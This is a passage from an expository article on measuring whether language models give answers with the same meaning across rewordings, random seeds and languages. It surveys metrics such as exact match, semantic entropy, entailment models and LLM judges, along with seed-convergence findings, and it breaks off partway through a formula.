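# Consistency of meaning across differently worded outputs from language models trained on the same data

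## What does it mean for two outputs to say the same thing?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chat assistants, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text it already has. A user who asks one twice for the capital of Morocco may get "Rabat" the first time and "The capital of Morocco is Rabat" the second. These replies differ in wording but give the same information, while "Rabat" and "Marrakesh" would be answers with different meanings. Researchers who study the consistency of language models ask how often meaning stays the same when wording changes. Here, a wording is the particular string of words, in any language, used to express a meaning. Consistency is agreement in meaning between two outputs, whether or not either is true.

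### Tokens, training and sampling

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, use a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so their models receive text as a sequence of whole numbers between 0 and 65,535. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive token in a text produces the probability of the whole text, which is why Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, describe a language model as a probability distribution over strings.

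A language model's corpus is the text it is trained on. In next-token training, the target at each position is the token that comes next in the corpus. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) splits its corpus into stretches of 2,049 tokens, using the first 2,048 as input and the last 2,048 as targets. The error at each position is the surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average surprisal. Each *PolyPythias* training step covers 1,024 stretches, or a little over two million tokens, and the full run takes 143,000 steps to cover some 300 billion tokens of English documents.

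Surprisal is measured on tokens, and meaning matters only as far as it helps to predict them. If the corpus continues with "Rabat is the capital" where the model favoured "The capital is Rabat", the model is penalised even though the two sentences mean the same thing.

A training run is one complete training of a model from its random starting weights. The seed is the number that determines the run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. Van der Wal and colleagues assembled ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each size, the runs used the same code, settings and corpus, and differed only in their seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that if models could fit the distribution behind their corpus perfectly, they would all converge on the same probabilities whatever the seed. Real models fit it imperfectly, so their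 probabilities can depend on the seed.

The program then turns the probabilities into an answer by sampling. It draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. Raising a setting called the temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be drawn; at temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy sampling. Suppose a model, asked about Morocco's capital, gives a probability of 0.5 to opening with "Rabat", 0.3 to "The" and 0.2 to "It". Half of its replies will start with "Rabat", and the rest may name the city a few words later. A model that had learned its corpus well would have to vary its wording in roughly this way, because people write the same fact in many forms and training pushes the model towards the distribution of what they write.

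In practice, setting the temperature to 0 often does not remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, traces the cause to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This shifts the probabilities slightly, so when two tokens are nearly tied, the model may choose a different one, which changes the text that follows. In one trial, the company generated 1,000 answers at temperature 0 to a single prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman and obtained 80 different texts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical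 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar effects from the batch size and from the number and version of the graphics processors, especially in models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

A comparison between two outputs needs a same-input baseline, which measures how often a model's outputs agree when it receives the same input twice. Without this baseline, an experimenter who rewords a question and gets a different answer cannot tell whether the rewording caused the change.

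### Wording, sense and reference

In his 1892 essay *On Sense and Reference*, the German logician Gottlob Frege started from a puzzle about equality. A statement of the form "*a* = *a*" is trivial, while "*a* = *b*" can be a discovery, yet both, if true, relate an object to itself. Frege's solution was to give every name both a reference, which is the object it stands for, and a sense, which contains the way the name presents that object. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to the planet Venus but have different senses, so it took astronomy to establish that they stand for the same body. Frege also gave a geometrical example. The three lines from the corners of a triangle to the midpoints of the opposite sides all meet at one point, so "the intersection of the first and second lines" and "the intersection of the second and third lines" have the same reference but different senses.

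Frege noted that the same sense can be expressed in different words, across languages and even within one language. Different senses can also share a reference.

Frege took the sense of a sentence to be the thought it expresses, and its reference to be its truth value, true or false. Neither is a good standard for comparing the outputs of language models. Truth values are too coarse because, as Frege himself concluded, all true sentences have the same reference, so "Rabat is the capital of Morocco" would agree with "5 is a prime number". Thoughts are too fine because two outputs can express different thoughts without disagreeing about the facts. Someone who had not learned that the morning star is the evening star might accept "The morning star is a body illuminated by the Sun" and reject the same sentence about the evening star. For Frege, that makes them two thoughts, even though both sentences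 describe the same planet in the same way.

The working standard lies between the two. Under it, **two answers agree if they name the same thing or are true in the same circumstances**. The second condition comes from possible-worlds semantics, one of the approaches described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010). In this approach, the content of a sentence is a rule that assigns "true" or "false" to every way the world might be, including ways it actually isn't. Two sentences have the same content when it is impossible for one to be true and the other false. If every animal with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa, then "This animal has a heart" and "This animal has kidneys" are true of the same animals. The sentences still differ in content, because a creature could have had one organ without the other.

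By this standard, "2 + 2 = 4" and "There are infinitely many prime numbers" say the same thing, because both are true in every possible circumstance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this consequence of possible-worlds semantics "highly counterintuitive". It is less of a problem in experiments, where both outputs answer the same question and researchers can compare the numbers they give. Context also matters, because words such as "I", "here" and "now" change their reference with the speaker, place and time. Even two outputs that both say "yes" disagree if one answers "Is Rabat the capital?" and the other answers "Is Marrakesh the capital?", so researchers have to read each output together with its question.

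### Added detail and shifted emphasis

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, counts two phrases, sentences or longer texts as paraphrases when they have the same meaning, however much their vocabulary and grammar differ. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" qualify, although they share no words. Such pairs are easy to judge, but it is harder to decide whether two answers say the same thing when one adds a correct detail.

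Wahle's example is "My dog is sick" beside "My chihuahua is sick". In conversation these often serve the same purpose, since "my" lets the hearer work out which animal the speaker means. Strictly, though, the second implies the first but not the reverse. The answers "Rabat" and "Rabat, which lies on the Atlantic coast" to the question about Morocco's capital name the same city, but only the longer one would be false if Rabat lay inland. They therefore agree if the experimenter compares only the replies to the question, but differ if the experimenter compares everything the outputs assert. For short factual questions, comparing only the replies seems sensible. But added details make up most of a long answer, and this method would count two biographies as consistent because they share a date of birth. A reported rate of consistency is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison was used.

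A paraphrase can also keep every fact but shift the emphasis. Frege called this aspect of language "colouring", and *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring* (Sander, 2019) collects his examples. For Frege, "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought, although the second is contemptuous. He said the same of switching between the active and passive voice, and of replacing "and" with "but", which suggests a contrast without asserting one.

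The working standard follows Frege and counts such pairs as agreeing. But "The treatment works, but it has side effects" and "The treatment has side effects, but it works" could well leave a patient with different intentions, even though they are true in the same circumstances. Sander finds it plausible that the dog and cur sentences are logically equivalent, but equally plausible that they are not equivalent for a thinker, who can have a belief about dogs without having one about curs. Wahle objects more generally to judging paraphrase as yes or no, because a single verdict hides which linguistic changes preserved the meaning. The standard loses little when the questions are about capitals and dates, but with advice or summaries it may count outputs as agreeing despite a difference the reader would care about.

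### Consistency and accuracy

An output is accurate if it matches the facts and consistent if it agrees with another output. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Marrakesh as Morocco's capital in English and Marrakesch in German. These answers are consistent, but both are wrong because the capital is Rabat.

Accuracy and consistency are distinct measures, but they constrain each other. Take a set of questions with one right answer each, and let *a* and *b* be the shares that a model answers correctly in two wordings. The model must be right in both wordings on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions, so its consistency cannot fall below that figure. Its consistency also cannot exceed 1 − |*a* − *b*|, because every question it gets right in only one wording is an inconsistency. A model with 90% accuracy in English and 80% in German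 must therefore be consistent on between 70% and 90% of the questions. If its accuracy is 50% in both languages, its consistency could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

A very accurate model is almost bound to be highly consistent. Measuring consistency is most informative when a model makes many errors, because it then shows whether the errors are the same across outputs. If two answers are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which.

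### Three comparisons

Researchers have studied the survival of meaning in three kinds of experiment, which differ in what they hold fixed.

Researchers can train separate models on the same corpus, as in the ten *PolyPythias* runs at each model size, and give them the same prompt. Apart from the randomness of sampling, any differences in the outputs then come from the starting weights and the order of the training data. If the outputs differ in meaning, chance in training determined part of what the models answer.

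Another kind of experiment keeps one model's weights fixed and varies the wording of the question. The experimenter collects the model's answers to a set of questions, translates or paraphrases the questions, collects a second set of answers and compares the two sets pair by pair. If the answers disagree more than they do when the same question is repeated unchanged, this indicates that wording affects the model's answer.

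The remaining comparison varies the training text. The experimenter teaches a model a fact in some wordings or languages and tests for it in others. Real facts are poorly suited to this because it is often impractical to count how many times a large corpus mentions each one in each language. Gaber and colleagues therefore invented 2,048 facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles", and generated varied documents paraphrasing each fact in each of two languages. They divided the facts into 16 groups of 128 and mixed the documents into the training text. Each group had a different pair of exposure targets, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. They then tested the model with multiple-choice questions that never appeared in training. If a model answers correctly in the language of the documents but not in the other, its knowledge of the fact has not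 transferred between the languages.

### The same corpus and the same content

"Trained on the same data" can mean that models share a corpus, so they learn from identical text, or that they share content, so one learns from translations or paraphrases of the other's training text. The *PolyPythias* runs share a corpus, with the small qualification that each seed produces 2,049-token stretches that no other seed does, because the software shuffles the documents before packing them.

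The bilingual experiments of Gaber and colleagues vary in how much content the two corpora share. Their Arabic corpus is a machine translation of their English one, but the team split the documents so that no model saw the same document in both languages. The invented facts are therefore the only content that the two halves share by design. Their Russian corpus is text that people wrote in Russian for the web, not a translation of the English corpus.

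The same team also built a case that tests the definition of identical text. They doubled the vocabulary to make two copies of English, called "cloned languages". If the original vocabulary has *V* entries, a word with token number *t* in the first copy has number *t* + *V* in the second. The copies have the same grammar, word order and spelling but separate token spaces (the sets of vocabulary entries that their texts use). In one version, both copies carried the same corpus, apart from the invented facts. A human reader would see the same documents twice, but the model receives two sets of number sequences with no numbers in common, so for the model the second copy is the same content in another wording.

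## How is sameness of meaning measured?

A reader can apply the working standard to a handful of answers, but experiments are too large for that. Ten answers to one question form 45 pairs, so ten answers to each of 1,000 questions form 45,000. Researchers therefore replace the standard with a measure that a program can compute, and each measure goes wrong on particular kinds of text. (They can also compare two models' next-token probabilities directly, but this compares choices of wording.)

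### Exact match

The simplest measure checks whether two answers are the same string. Programs usually normalise the answers first to remove differences that don't affect meaning. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) puts short answers in lower case and strips punctuation and articles before comparing them. For numbers, it removes units and thousands separators and accepts a relative difference of up to one part in a million. Consistency is then the fraction of answer pairs that match.

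Exact match rarely counts answers with different meanings as the same, but it often misses agreement between answers that are worded differently. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". Stripping the units doesn't help, since it leaves 10 and 0.10.

Many sets of factual questions list the accepted forms of each correct answer, and two answers count as agreeing if both are on the list. But the lists don't cover wrong answers. If two models are asked for the capital of Morocco and one answers "Marrakesh" while the other answers "Marrakech", neither answer is on the list for Rabat, so two spellings of the same wrong answer are counted as a disagreement. This is a problem because shared errors are the best evidence that two models agree for some reason other than both being right. Searching for the accepted name inside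 a longer answer makes it possible to accept "It is Rabat", but it also accepts "The capital is not Rabat".

Some researchers relax exact match by measuring word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, calculates the fraction of each text that the series covers, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. According to McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, earlier work accepted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3 against the reference answer. "Rabat" and "The capital of Morocco is Rabat" share one word, which is all of the first text and a sixth of the second, so they score 0.29 and fall below the threshold. "The capital of Morocco is Marrakesh" shares five of its six words with the Rabat sentence, so it scores 0.83 and passes.

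### Agreement corrected for chance

Two models can agree often simply because both are often right. To measure agreement beyond that, researchers compare the observed rate with the rate they would expect by chance:

*corrected agreement* = (*observed* − *expected*) / (1 − *expected*)

The result is 0 when the models agree exactly as often as expected, and 1 when they always agree.

Suppose two models answer questions with four options each, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 60%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. If their errors are also spread evenly over the three wrong options, they pick the same wrong option on a third of that 8%, or 2.7%. Their expected agreement is therefore 48% + 2.7% = 50.7%. If they actually agree on 65% of the questions, their agreement corrected for chance is only (0.65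 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) = 0.29.

These models' accuracies are 20 percentage points apart, so they can agree on at most 80% of the questions, and their corrected figure can be at most 0.59. Treating 1 as the maximum would understate how similar they are.

The figure also depends on what counts as chance. If all errors on each question fall on the same wrong option, the expected agreement rises to 56% and the corrected figure drops to 0.20. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for comparing two raters, uses the same formula but calculates the expected rate from how often each rater uses each label. If both models choose the letters A to D equally often, that rate is 25% and the corrected figure is 0.53. Unlike the version based on accuracy, Cohen's version gives models credit for agreeing on correct answers. The choice matters most when comparing models from different developers, which often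 differ in accuracy.

Open-ended questions have no fixed number of wrong answers, so it is hard to estimate how often models would make the same error by chance. Researchers need a way to compare the meanings of free-text answers to these questions.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained encoder model computes from a text. Encoders learn to give texts with similar content similar lists. If **u** and **v** are the lists for two answers, treated as vectors, their cosine similarity is

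cos θ = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

where the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries and |**u**| is the length of the vector. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, measure how consistent a model's sampled answers are by encoding each answer as a vector and averaging the similarity over all pairs. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead sorts the vectors into groups and measures how the answers spread over the groups. Both methods need little computation because the encoder processes each answer once instead of once per pair.

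The weakness of encoder-based similarity scores is that they reflect everything in a text, while the answer to a question may be one word. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,000 correct answers so that only the key fact changed, for example by attributing *The Origin of Species* to Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin. An off-the-shelf encoder gave these contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. It gave an average of only 0.362 to 1,000 equivalent pairs, each made up of a full correct sentence and just the name from the answer list. Because the contradictory pairs scored higher on average than the equivalent ones, no similarity threshold could sort both groups correctly.

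The team then trained the encoder on triplets of answers to the same question, two correct and one wrong, to place the correct answers closer together and the wrong one farther away. Its scores changed to 0.45 for the contradictory pairs and 0.574 for the sentences and names. The contradictory pairs correctly score lower, but the gap is small, and the training questions came from a different part of the same collection as the test.

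### Bidirectional entailment and semantic entropy

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Under bidirectional entailment, two answers are equivalent when each entails the other, which is close to requiring that they be true in the same circumstances. An entailment model is a language model, usually a small one, trained on labelled sentence pairs to classify a pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

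*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses an entailment model to sort a language model's sampled answers into clusters. The method puts the question before each answer, because "Paris" by itself asserts nothing and so cannot entail that Paris is the capital of France. It then takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing cluster. If the entailment model classifies each of the two answers as entailing the other, the new answer joins that cluster. An answer that matches no existing cluster starts a new one.

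Semantic entropy measures how the answers spread over these clusters:

SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster *c*, and the sum runs over all clusters. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is 0 when every answer has the same meaning and ln *k* when *k* meanings are equally common. Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities the language model assigned to the answers in each cluster. Many commercial services do not reveal those probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a discrete version that counts the answers instead. McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions produce nearly identical distributions on average.

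Suppose ten answers to the question about Morocco's capital consist of 4 "Rabat", 3 "It is Rabat", 2 "Marrakesh" and 1 "Marrakech". If every string counts separately, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 1.28 nats. If the answers are grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is 0.61 nats, so more than half of the apparent uncertainty came from differences in wording.

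Entropies are hard to read as rates of agreement, but the same clusters also give the same-input baseline, which is how often answers to an identical question agree. Of the 45 pairs among the ten answers, 10 (22%) match as strings and 24 (53%) match in meaning. If answers to the original and reworded questions also matched in meaning 53% of the time, the rewording would have had no visible effect.

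Semantic entropy is calculated from one model's answers to one question, so low entropy in two models doesn't imply that they agree. One could always answer "Rabat" and the other always "Marrakesh", and both would have an entropy of 0. To compare the models, a researcher has to cluster their answers together or compare pairs with one answer from each.

Small samples also bias the result. McCabe and colleagues found that entropies from a few samples were lower on average than entropies from 100, because small samples miss rare meanings. If a model's five possible meanings have frequencies in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3 : 1/4 : 1/5, the rarest should appear less than once in ten answers. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed. A standard correction uses the share of samples whose category appeared only once as the probability that the next sample will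 belong to a new category. McCabe and colleagues adapted this idea and got closer to the 100-sample values in all 20 of their combinations of model and question set.

### Extra detail and chains of pairs

The entailment test separates two outputs when one adds information to the other. It puts "Rabat" and "Rabat, which lies on the Atlantic coast" into different clusters because the first doesn't entail the second. The test compares everything the outputs assert, even when an experimenter wants to compare only their answers to the question.

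Hoche and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 questions. For each, they sampled 20 answers, kept the correct ones and paired the shortest with the longest, such as "Charles Darwin" with a sentence that also gives the year of publication. The entailment model's average probability of entailment, over both directions and all pairs, was 0.291.

Extra detail probably explains only part of this result. If the long answers had reliably entailed the short ones, that alone would have brought the average to about 0.5, so the model must often have rejected entailment in that direction too. The form of the short answers may be the cause, since entailment models learn mostly from complete sentences. When the team paired full sentences with bare names from the answer list, the score was similar, at 0.265. The pairs are also extreme by design, so 0.291 is a poor guide to how often entailment fails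 on answers of similar length.

Clustering is also difficult because matching may not be transitive: *A* can match *B* and *B* can match *C* without *A* matching *C*. True mutual entailment is transitive, which is why Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of a cluster. But an entailment model judges each pair separately and makes mistakes, so its judgments may not be transitive. Matching by a similarity threshold is not transitive even when the program makes no mistakes. Suppose three answers are represented by vectors at 0°, 30° and 60° in a plane. Neighbouring vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87, and the outer two have a similarity of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the middle answer matches both of the others, but they do not match each other.

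In an example from Chejarla, the same three dates give different entropies depending on their order. His comparison rule treats a missing month or day as compatible with any value, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000. If "2000" comes first in the sample, the other two join its cluster and the entropy is 0. If 1 January comes first, "2000" joins it but 2 February starts a new cluster, and the entropy is 0.64 nats. Chejarla's own method avoids this problem by comparing every answer with one fixed answer instead of forming clusters. Researchers who need clusters can shuffle the answers and check whether the entropy changes.

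### A language model as judge

A researcher can also ask a large language model whether two answers mean the same. Farquhar and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first answer semantically entails the second, in a prompt reproduced by McCabe and colleagues. The model could reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". As with a small entailment model, the program runs the check in both directions. A prompt can instead request a rating from 0 to 100, but the researcher must then choose a threshold to turn the rating into a verdict.

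The advantage of a judge is that a researcher can specify in the prompt what to compare. The researcher can have it compare everything the outputs assert, or only their answers to the question, by telling it to ignore correct details that the question didn't ask for. Asking the judge about entailment gives up this advantage because it brings back the strict test.

A judge is a language model, so its verdicts may vary with the wording of the prompt or from one call to the next. Chejarla repeatedly asked eight models the same quiz questions at temperature 0 through a commercial service and found that 7.7% of the answers changed. The rate for verdicts could be higher or lower, but it would be unwise to assume it is zero. Giving the judge the same pairs twice would show how much of a measured inconsistency comes from the judge. Companies also retire commercial models. McCabe and colleagues had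 to use GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5, so nobody can now rerun the original measurement exactly.

### Agreement across paraphrases

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, propose a measure for one model answering several versions of a question. The experimenter writes *k* paraphrases, collects the model's most probable answer to each, and finds the share that gives the most common answer:

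PC@*k* = (*number of paraphrases that yield the most common answer*) / *k*

PC stands for paraphrase consistency. If the ten Moroccan answers had come from ten paraphrases, PC@10 would be 0.4 by exact match and 0.7 by meaning. Calculating PC@*k* therefore requires one of the other measures to decide which answers are the same, and that measure's errors affect the result. Flouro and Chadwick remark that their model "scatters across answer formats" on arithmetic problems, which suggests that part of the inconsistency they measured was in wording.

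The measure does not depend on how the remaining answers divide. Seven answers of "Rabat" and three of "Marrakesh" score 0.7, and so do seven of "Rabat" and one each of three other cities, though the second set contains fewer agreeing pairs. With *k* paraphrases, the score also cannot fall below 1/*k*, so a model that never repeats an answer still scores 0.1 with ten paraphrases and 0.2 with five.

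PC@*k* also needs a same-input baseline, obtained by asking the model one version of the question *k* times. Flouro and Chadwick argue that taking the most probable answer removes sampling noise, and that any remaining variation therefore comes from the model's response to the paraphrase. However, the Thinking Machines trial with 1,000 identical prompts showed that answers can vary even at temperature 0.

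A high PC@10 score does not mean the answer is correct. When asked for the largest planet, a small model gave scattered answers, including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and scored 0.2. After Flouro and Chadwick compressed the model, it answered "the largest planet is the sun" to six of the ten paraphrases of the question and scored 0.6.

### How well do the measures match human judgment?

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment test against 300 generated answers that they had labelled by hand. The test was right for 92.7% of the answers to general-knowledge questions and 95.5% of the answers to questions about a given passage.

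McCabe and colleagues made a broader comparison of automatic methods for grouping responses by meaning. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 100 responses to each of 131 questions with several acceptable answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". One annotator grouped the responses by meaning, and the team then counted how often each method agreed with the annotator on whether two responses belonged together. They reported results separately for the questions where the annotator had put all the responses in one group.

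| Method | Agreement on pairs, several meanings | Agreement on pairs, one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini judging entailment | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, strict distance limit (0.05) | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, loose distance limit (0.15) | 0.66 | 0.76 |

In the last column, the annotator considered all the responses equivalent, so every disagreement is a false split. On these questions, a researcher would have reported 89% consistency using the entailment model and 80% using GPT-4o-mini, instead of 100%. In an experiment that relies on such a measure, an inconsistency of 10 or 20 percentage points could therefore come entirely from the measure.

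The figures for questions with several meanings are harder to interpret because they are not corrected for chance. If most pairs of responses differ in meaning, a method that labelled every pair different would score well. McCabe and colleagues also report normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the automatic groups carry no information about the annotator's groups and 1 when the two are identical. GPT-4o-mini scores 0.72 on this measure and the entailment model 0.64, which reverses their order. The embeddings score from 0.71 with the strict threshold to 0.27 with the loose one, so their clusters depend heavily on a threshold that a researcher has to choose in advance. The comparison does not clearly favour either GPT-4o-mini or the entailment model.

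Measures can also merge answers that differ in meaning. Chejarla ran a small entailment model on 297,463 pairs of short answers, and it merged 9,812 of them. As the only rater, he checked a random 200 of the merged pairs and judged 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. The true rate of clear errors could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%. Ten of the 16 errors merged short proper nouns, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi". He expects that a larger model would avoid most of these errors. The audit covered only merged pairs, so it doesn't show how many equivalent answers the model kept apart.

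False splits make outputs look less consistent than they are, and false merges make them look more consistent. These errors can partly cancel in an average, which is one reason to check a sample of each by hand.

### Choosing a measure

For short facts, the most reliable method is to ask the model for an option letter, a number or a bare name, so that normalised answers can be compared by exact match with little need for judgement. Chejarla tested whether a model's agreement with itself or with other models could identify its wrong answers. On two sets of short-answer questions, replacing exact match with a small entailment model made this detection slightly worse. Exact match still misses alternative spellings and names, so a judge model or a person should check the mismatches, especially those where both answers are wrong. A comparison of two models should also report each model's accuracy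 and correct the agreement rate for chance.

Measures that compare whole texts work poorly on long ones. Two biographies of the same person will almost always contain details that the other lacks, so nearly every pair would fail a test of bidirectional entailment. Embedding similarity would be high for nearly every pair because the topic is the same. It is better to divide one text into sentences or single claims and check each against the other text in one direction only. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that McCabe and colleagues describe, compares each sentence of one response with several further responses to the same prompt. Contradictions and omissions should be counted separately, because a claim that the other text contradicts is a real inconsistency, while one that it merely omits may reflect a choice of what to mention.

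Exact match is of little use across languages unless the experimenter prepares the answers, either by writing multiple-choice questions with matched options or by listing each entity's names in every language, so that "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German count as one answer. The RankC score also relies on matched candidates and compares how a model ranks them in two languages. For free text, a researcher can translate both answers into one language and then apply an entailment model or a judge, but a translation error will look like an inconsistency in the model. All the validation figures above come from English questions and answers. Applying these measures to Arabic or Russian would require repeating the hand checks in those languages, because a measure that works less well in one language would make the model seem less consistent there.

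## Do models trained on identical data say the same things?

Researchers can test how far training data determine a model's answers by training the same model twice and changing only the random seed. Both runs use the same corpus, architecture (the design of the network) and settings, so they have the same opportunity to learn every fact. They usually end with similar average scores but agree less well on individual questions. In very small models, next-token probabilities differ between runs about as much at the end of training as at the start.

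### Measuring the distance between two models

Fehlauer and colleagues compare models with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If two models give token *s* the probabilities *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) in the same context, then

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) ln [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)]

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The value is the average extra surprisal of someone who uses *q* to predict text that really follows *p*. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as the negative of this divergence, averaged over pairs of models trained from different seeds and over many contexts. Convergence therefore rises towards 0 as models become more alike.

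Earlier work often used the correlation between two models' surprisals instead, which can understate or overstate how similar the models are. Two untrained models give every token nearly the same probability, so their predictions are almost identical, but their surprisals hardly correlate because the small differences between tokens are noise. Two models that ignore context and follow word frequencies, one at a higher temperature than the other, have a correlation near 1 although their probabilities differ.

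The team took five of the ten *PolyPythias* runs at each model size and compared their predictions for 4,662 tokens of held-out text at intervals throughout training.

### Four phases of training

Similarity between seeds did not rise steadily. It went through four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | barely changes | nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
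| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | rises steeply | overall word frequencies, regardless of context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | falls steeply | words that depend on context |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | rises slowly, faster in larger models | words that depend on context |

By step 2,000 the models had processed about 4 billion of their 300 billion tokens, so the first three phases make up less than 2% of training.

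The sharp divergence is surprising because the models' average surprisal fell almost continuously, which means that each came closer to the distribution of the corpus while moving away from the others. For example, suppose a corpus always continues "The capital of Morocco is" with "Rabat" and "The capital of Kenya is" with "Nairobi", and the two sentences are equally common. Two models that have learned only the word frequencies give each city a probability of 0.5 in both contexts, so their predictions are identical and their average surprisal is 0.69 nats. One model then learns the first sentence and gives "Rabat" a probability of 0.9, while the other learns the second and gives "Nairobi" 0.9. Each model's average surprisal drops to 0.40 nats, but the average divergence between them rises from 0 to 0.44. Once each model learns the other sentence equally well, the divergence returns to 0.

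If real training works like this, more training should remove the divergence. That seems only partly true. The larger models grew more alike after step 2,000, but the smallest hardly did. Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution.

The cause of the reconvergence is uncertain. It coincides with the models getting better at using distant context, which researchers attribute to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. But the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, also peaks at around step 2,000, according to van der Wal and colleagues. Smaller changes after that could help the models reconverge. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because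 the three smallest models had the same learning rates and still converged to different degrees.

One of the runs may also have distorted the result for the largest size. Van der Wal and colleagues identified two outliers among their 410-million-weight runs, seeds 3 and 4, whose training error spiked and accuracy suddenly dropped. Seed 3 is among the five that Fehlauer and colleagues used, and they do not mention excluding it. It is in four of the ten possible pairs, so the published average probably understates how alike ordinary runs of that size are.

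The researchers also compared the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For each pair, they rescaled a model's probabilities for the two sentences to add up to 1, then measured the divergence between models on this two-way choice. The pattern was broadly the same. They also tested MultiBERT, a set of models that learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. No public versions are available between training steps 0 and 20,000, so they could not test the first two phases, but the later divergence and slow reconvergence appeared again.

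### Which words do the models agree on?

The averages hide large differences between types of word. Function words, such as "the", "she", "of" and "must", ended training with fairly similar probabilities across seeds. The probabilities of nouns, verbs and adjectives diverged more sharply in the third phase and ended further apart. In the models with 410 million weights, the probabilities of nouns were as far apart after training as before it, and in some cases further apart.

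Frequency had a similar effect. The models' predictions for common tokens stayed close, while those for rare tokens ended further apart than at the start. Since function words are also common, Fehlauer and colleagues fitted a regression that included both frequency and word class, which supported their main results. Predictions converged strongly for tokens that a trained model could predict with near certainty. Among less predictable tokens, surprisal made little difference to convergence.

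Individual cases vary even more. The word ending "ptions" had a divergence of 0.01, a middling token about 0.41, and the capital letters "LEY" 2.87. This instability seems to depend partly on the text, not just on chance differences between runs. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) measured how much each token's surprisal varied across training runs. Scores from different sets of three runs had a correlation of 0.80, though there were only five runs in total, so any two sets shared at least one, which would have raised the correlation somewhat.

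Models that agree on grammar but predict different nouns and rare words don't necessarily disagree on facts. Those words carry most of the factual content, but they also have the most synonyms. For example, one model may predict "car" where another predicts "automobile", with no difference in meaning.

### Separating wording from content

A rule of probability called the chain rule makes it possible to separate these cases. If the possible answers are sorted into groups with the same meaning, then

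KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *P*(*m*) ln [*P*(*m*) / *Q*(*m*)] + Σ *P*(*m*) KL(*p*ₘ ‖ *q*ₘ)

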